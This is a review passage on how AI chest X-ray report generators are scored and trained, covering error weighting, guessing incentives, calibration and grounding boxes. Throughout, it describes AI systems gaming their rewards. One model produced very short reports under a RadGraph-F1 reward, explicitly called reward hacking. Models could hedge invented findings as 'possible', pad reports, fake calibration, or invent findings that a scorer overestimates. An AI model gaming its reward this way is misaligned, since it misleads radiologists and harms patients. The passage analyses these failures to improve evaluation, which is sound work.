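Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, weight each error by its consequences. An urgent finding such as a tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening form of collapsed lung, has a weight of 1. A nodule has 0.5, a harmless extra rib 0.25, and an expected change of old age 0. The weights take account of the patient, so hardened arteries count for nothing at 75 but may matter at 25. The basic score is

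S = (C − E_false) / W_ref,

where C is the credit for correct findings, E_false the total weight of the false ones, and W_ref the total weight of everything in the radiologist's report. A blank "all normal" report on an abnormal film scores 0. On a normal film, a report without false findings scores 1, and one whose false findings have a total weight of E scores −E / (1 + E).

Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on 30 sets of reports that three chest radiologists had ranked. CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists on all 30, GREEN on 10, and every other score on 8 or fewer. GREEN got none of the three sets about penalizing false findings right. The same team designed both CRIMSON and the test, which makes the perfect result less convincing. But CRIMSON also fairly closely matched error counts by six other radiologists on an existing set of 50 cases.

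As a training reward, the formula would favor leaving out a finding even when it is slightly more likely than not to be real. Suppose that a film is normal apart from a possible nodule. If the nodule is real, reporting it scores 1 and silence scores 0. If it isn't, silence scores 1 and reporting scores −0.33. Reporting therefore gains 1 point or loses 1.33 relative to silence, so it scores better on average only if the nodule is more than 57% likely. For a tension pneumothorax the threshold is 60%, which would be reckless for a condition that can kill within the hour. Weighting errors by severity makes both misses and false alarms count for more, but it doesn't penalize a miss more than a false alarm. CRIMSON offers the formula for grading reports, where this matters less, but a developer who used it as the only reward would probably get a model that omits findings too often.

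### Does grading reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at OpenAI, argue more generally that most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses therefore gets a higher score than one that has the same knowledge but says when it is unsure, and developers who compete on these tests will build models that guess. Of ten popular tests that the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

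Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The algebra is the same as for the nodule, except that the loss from not answering is the point a correct answer would have earned. The table compares the thresholds.

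| How errors count | Worth answering or reporting above |
|---|---|
| No deduction for a wrong answer | 0% |
| A missed finding costs 49 times as much as a false one | 2% |
| A missed finding costs 9 times as much as a false one | 10% |
| F1, for a system that scores 0.4 | 20% |
| CRIMSON, for a nodule on an otherwise normal film | 57% |
| Kalai and colleagues' deduction of 9 points for a wrong answer | 90% |

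The argument fits yes-or-no questions about images well, since a model that must answer "yes" or "no" can't decline. It fits drafted reports less well. If a report doesn't mention a nodule, most doctors will assume that there is none, not that the model was unsure. And when a radiologist does express doubt about a nodule, the patient usually still has a CT scan, so expressing doubt has consequences that it wouldn't have in a quiz.

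Some scoring programs don't penalize false findings that are worded as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues and Idoko and colleagues both counted an uncertain mention as no mention. Under that rule, a model could put "possible" in front of every invented finding without lowering its score. Both the score and the fear of missed-diagnosis suits would then encourage developers to build models that report doubtful findings as "possible".

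### Training against invention

Researchers have tried to reduce invented findings at each stage of training. Their reported results have improved, but patients can't be sure they benefit. Most studies report a combined score, which can improve because a model invents fewer findings, misses fewer, or writes more like the radiologist.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model with a reward that combines three measures of similarity to the radiologist's report. The model's score on GREEN, a measure that was not part of the reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7 out of 100, so the improvement was not limited to the measures it was trained on. They also tried rewarding the model on RadGraph-F1 alone, which compares the findings in two reports and the relations between them. Only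 that measure improved, and the reports became very short. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. GREEN seems open to reward hacking too, but through longer reports, which can inflate the score.

Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, made their model draw a box around each region of the chest and describe it before writing the report. When they rewarded only box placement, the model placed the boxes well but duplicated findings. Rewarding only correct findings led the model to attach them to the wrong regions, and the results were worse than with no reward at all. To fix this, they gave credit for a finding only if its box overlapped the true region by more than a set amount. The model scored 27.9 on RadGraph-F1, compared with 26.7 for the best rival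 on the same collection. That is a small gain, and the score doesn't separate invented findings from omitted ones.

*RadHiera* (2025) deals with reports that contradict themselves. Part of its reward falls to zero if the conclusion names a diagnosis that the findings section doesn't contain. A model can satisfy the rule by putting an invented nodule in both sections, or by leaving the conclusion empty.

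All rewards that rely on a radiologist's report penalize a model for correctly reporting findings the radiologist left out. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore treat an unmentioned finding as unknown instead of absent, and correct the training with an estimate of how many patients really have it. When they deleted 30% of the true mentions in a test, the corrected model kept its sensitivity at about 76%, while the uncorrected model's sensitivity fell. The two models had similar specificity. The estimate works much like a threshold. If it is too high, the model reports too many findings, and some of their models did lose a little specificity on real reports. The method didn't help with enlarged hearts, probably because radiologists don't leave them out at random.

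*ECHO* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of what reports leave out. Radiologists often describe what is abnormal and cover the rest with a phrase such as "no other significant abnormality", which teaches a model little about normal anatomy. *ECHO* attributes both invented and missed findings to this lack of detail. It rewrites every training report to describe each region explicitly, and reports fewer errors as a result. But if the radiologist had left out a real finding, the rewritten report would presumably describe that region as normal.

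Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* that unmentioned findings can also distort measurements of progress. They trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, which did not see the X-ray, used the checklist to judge whether a sentence from a report was supported, and the first model was rewarded when that judgment matched the label. On new patients, the ability to tell supported from unsupported sentences improved by about 12 percentage points, according to two checkers not used in training. One of these checkers may have rejected more true sentences than the researchers' limit allowed.

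They then compared eight checking models on true sentences such as "no pleural effusion" when the checklist didn't mention an effusion. One accepted 1% of these sentences and another accepted 97%. Converting blank checklist entries to "absent" raised the gain measured by the checker used in training from 3.8 to 6.0 points, and lowered the gain measured by an independent checker from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither change was clear on its own, but the difference between the checkers was. A developer could therefore advertise a larger improvement by choosing a more favorable checker.

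### What would a better target measure?

For the woman in the biopsy case, the most relevant figure is how often software reports something harmful on a normal film. A simple count of false findings would mislead. Suppose that over 1,000 normal films one system falsely reports 100 harmless extra ribs, and another falsely reports 40 nodules and 20 tension pneumothoraces. With Baharoon and colleagues' weights, the first scores 25 and the second scores 40. The weights are open to argument, but they correctly rank the second system as worse.

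The easiest way to do well on this measure is to report almost nothing, so it must be paired with a count of missed findings on abnormal films. A developer could also do well by choosing young, healthy patients as its normal cases, or by training the model to avoid unsupported findings only when a film looks normal. The measure would have to count hedged findings too, and someone must confirm that the films are normal, preferably with a CT scan. *RadRef* avoids the radiologist's report by comparing a draft with another model's estimates of what the image shows, but for some findings those estimates are too high or too low whatever the film shows. A model trained on that score could learn to invent the findings that the scoring model tends to overestimate.

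Another useful measure is whether the software's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a confidence to its reports. In the version that rates each sentence, the reward is log(q) if the radiologist's report supports the sentence and log(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the stated confidence. Stating 90% confidence earns −0.11 if the sentence is supported and −2.30 if it isn't, while stating 50% earns −0.69 either way. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the sentence is supported.

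The average gap between confidence and measured quality fell from 0.642 to 0.106 for whole reports, but only from 0.438 to 0.239 for single sentences. The model gave its highest confidence to just 53 of 6,317 sentences, and the radiologist's report supported 64% of those, compared with 42% of all sentences. Deleting all the other sentences would have removed much correct content, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for the radiologist instead.

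Calibration is easy to fake if a buyer looks only at the average gap. A model that attached 42% confidence to every sentence would have a gap of almost zero, but its figures wouldn't help the radiologist tell good sentences from bad. The logarithmic reward is harder to game, because a model that can tell them apart gets a higher reward when its confidence figures reflect the difference. But a model could still raise its average reward by padding the report with safe sentences about normal bones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by training only the confidence figures, not the text.

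A marked region for each claim would show the radiologist where to look. It would also expose inventions such as "unchanged", which no part of a single film can support. However, the boxes can be imprecise. Musinguzi and colleagues require an overlap of more than 0.25, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box that contains the whole region and is almost four times as large still passes, though it loses part of the reward for location. A more serious problem is that their boxes mark anatomy, so a box around the right upper lung is correct whether or not there is a nodule in it. During training, developers can catch the false nodule by checking the reference report, but a hospital has no such report for a new patient.

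The number of errors left after the doctor's review is the measure closest to what happens to patients. Alshahrani and Behzad cite studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which AI alone had false-positive rates of 5.8% to 27.6%, and 2.4% to 12.6% remained after radiologists' review. The ranges come from different studies, so they don't show how much review improved any one product's results, but they suggest that review leaves many errors in place. A developer could make its result look better by recruiting specialists, giving them plenty of time and telling them to expect mistakes. It could also let the final judges see the AI's draft, which may influence them as it influenced the first reader.

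Developers may be tempted to use an easier substitute, the share of drafts that radiologists sign unchanged, because reporting software can record it automatically. Using it as a reward would be dangerous because it would penalise obvious false findings but reward believable ones, such as a nonexistent 14-millimetre nodule, whenever a busy radiologist signed the draft without correcting them.
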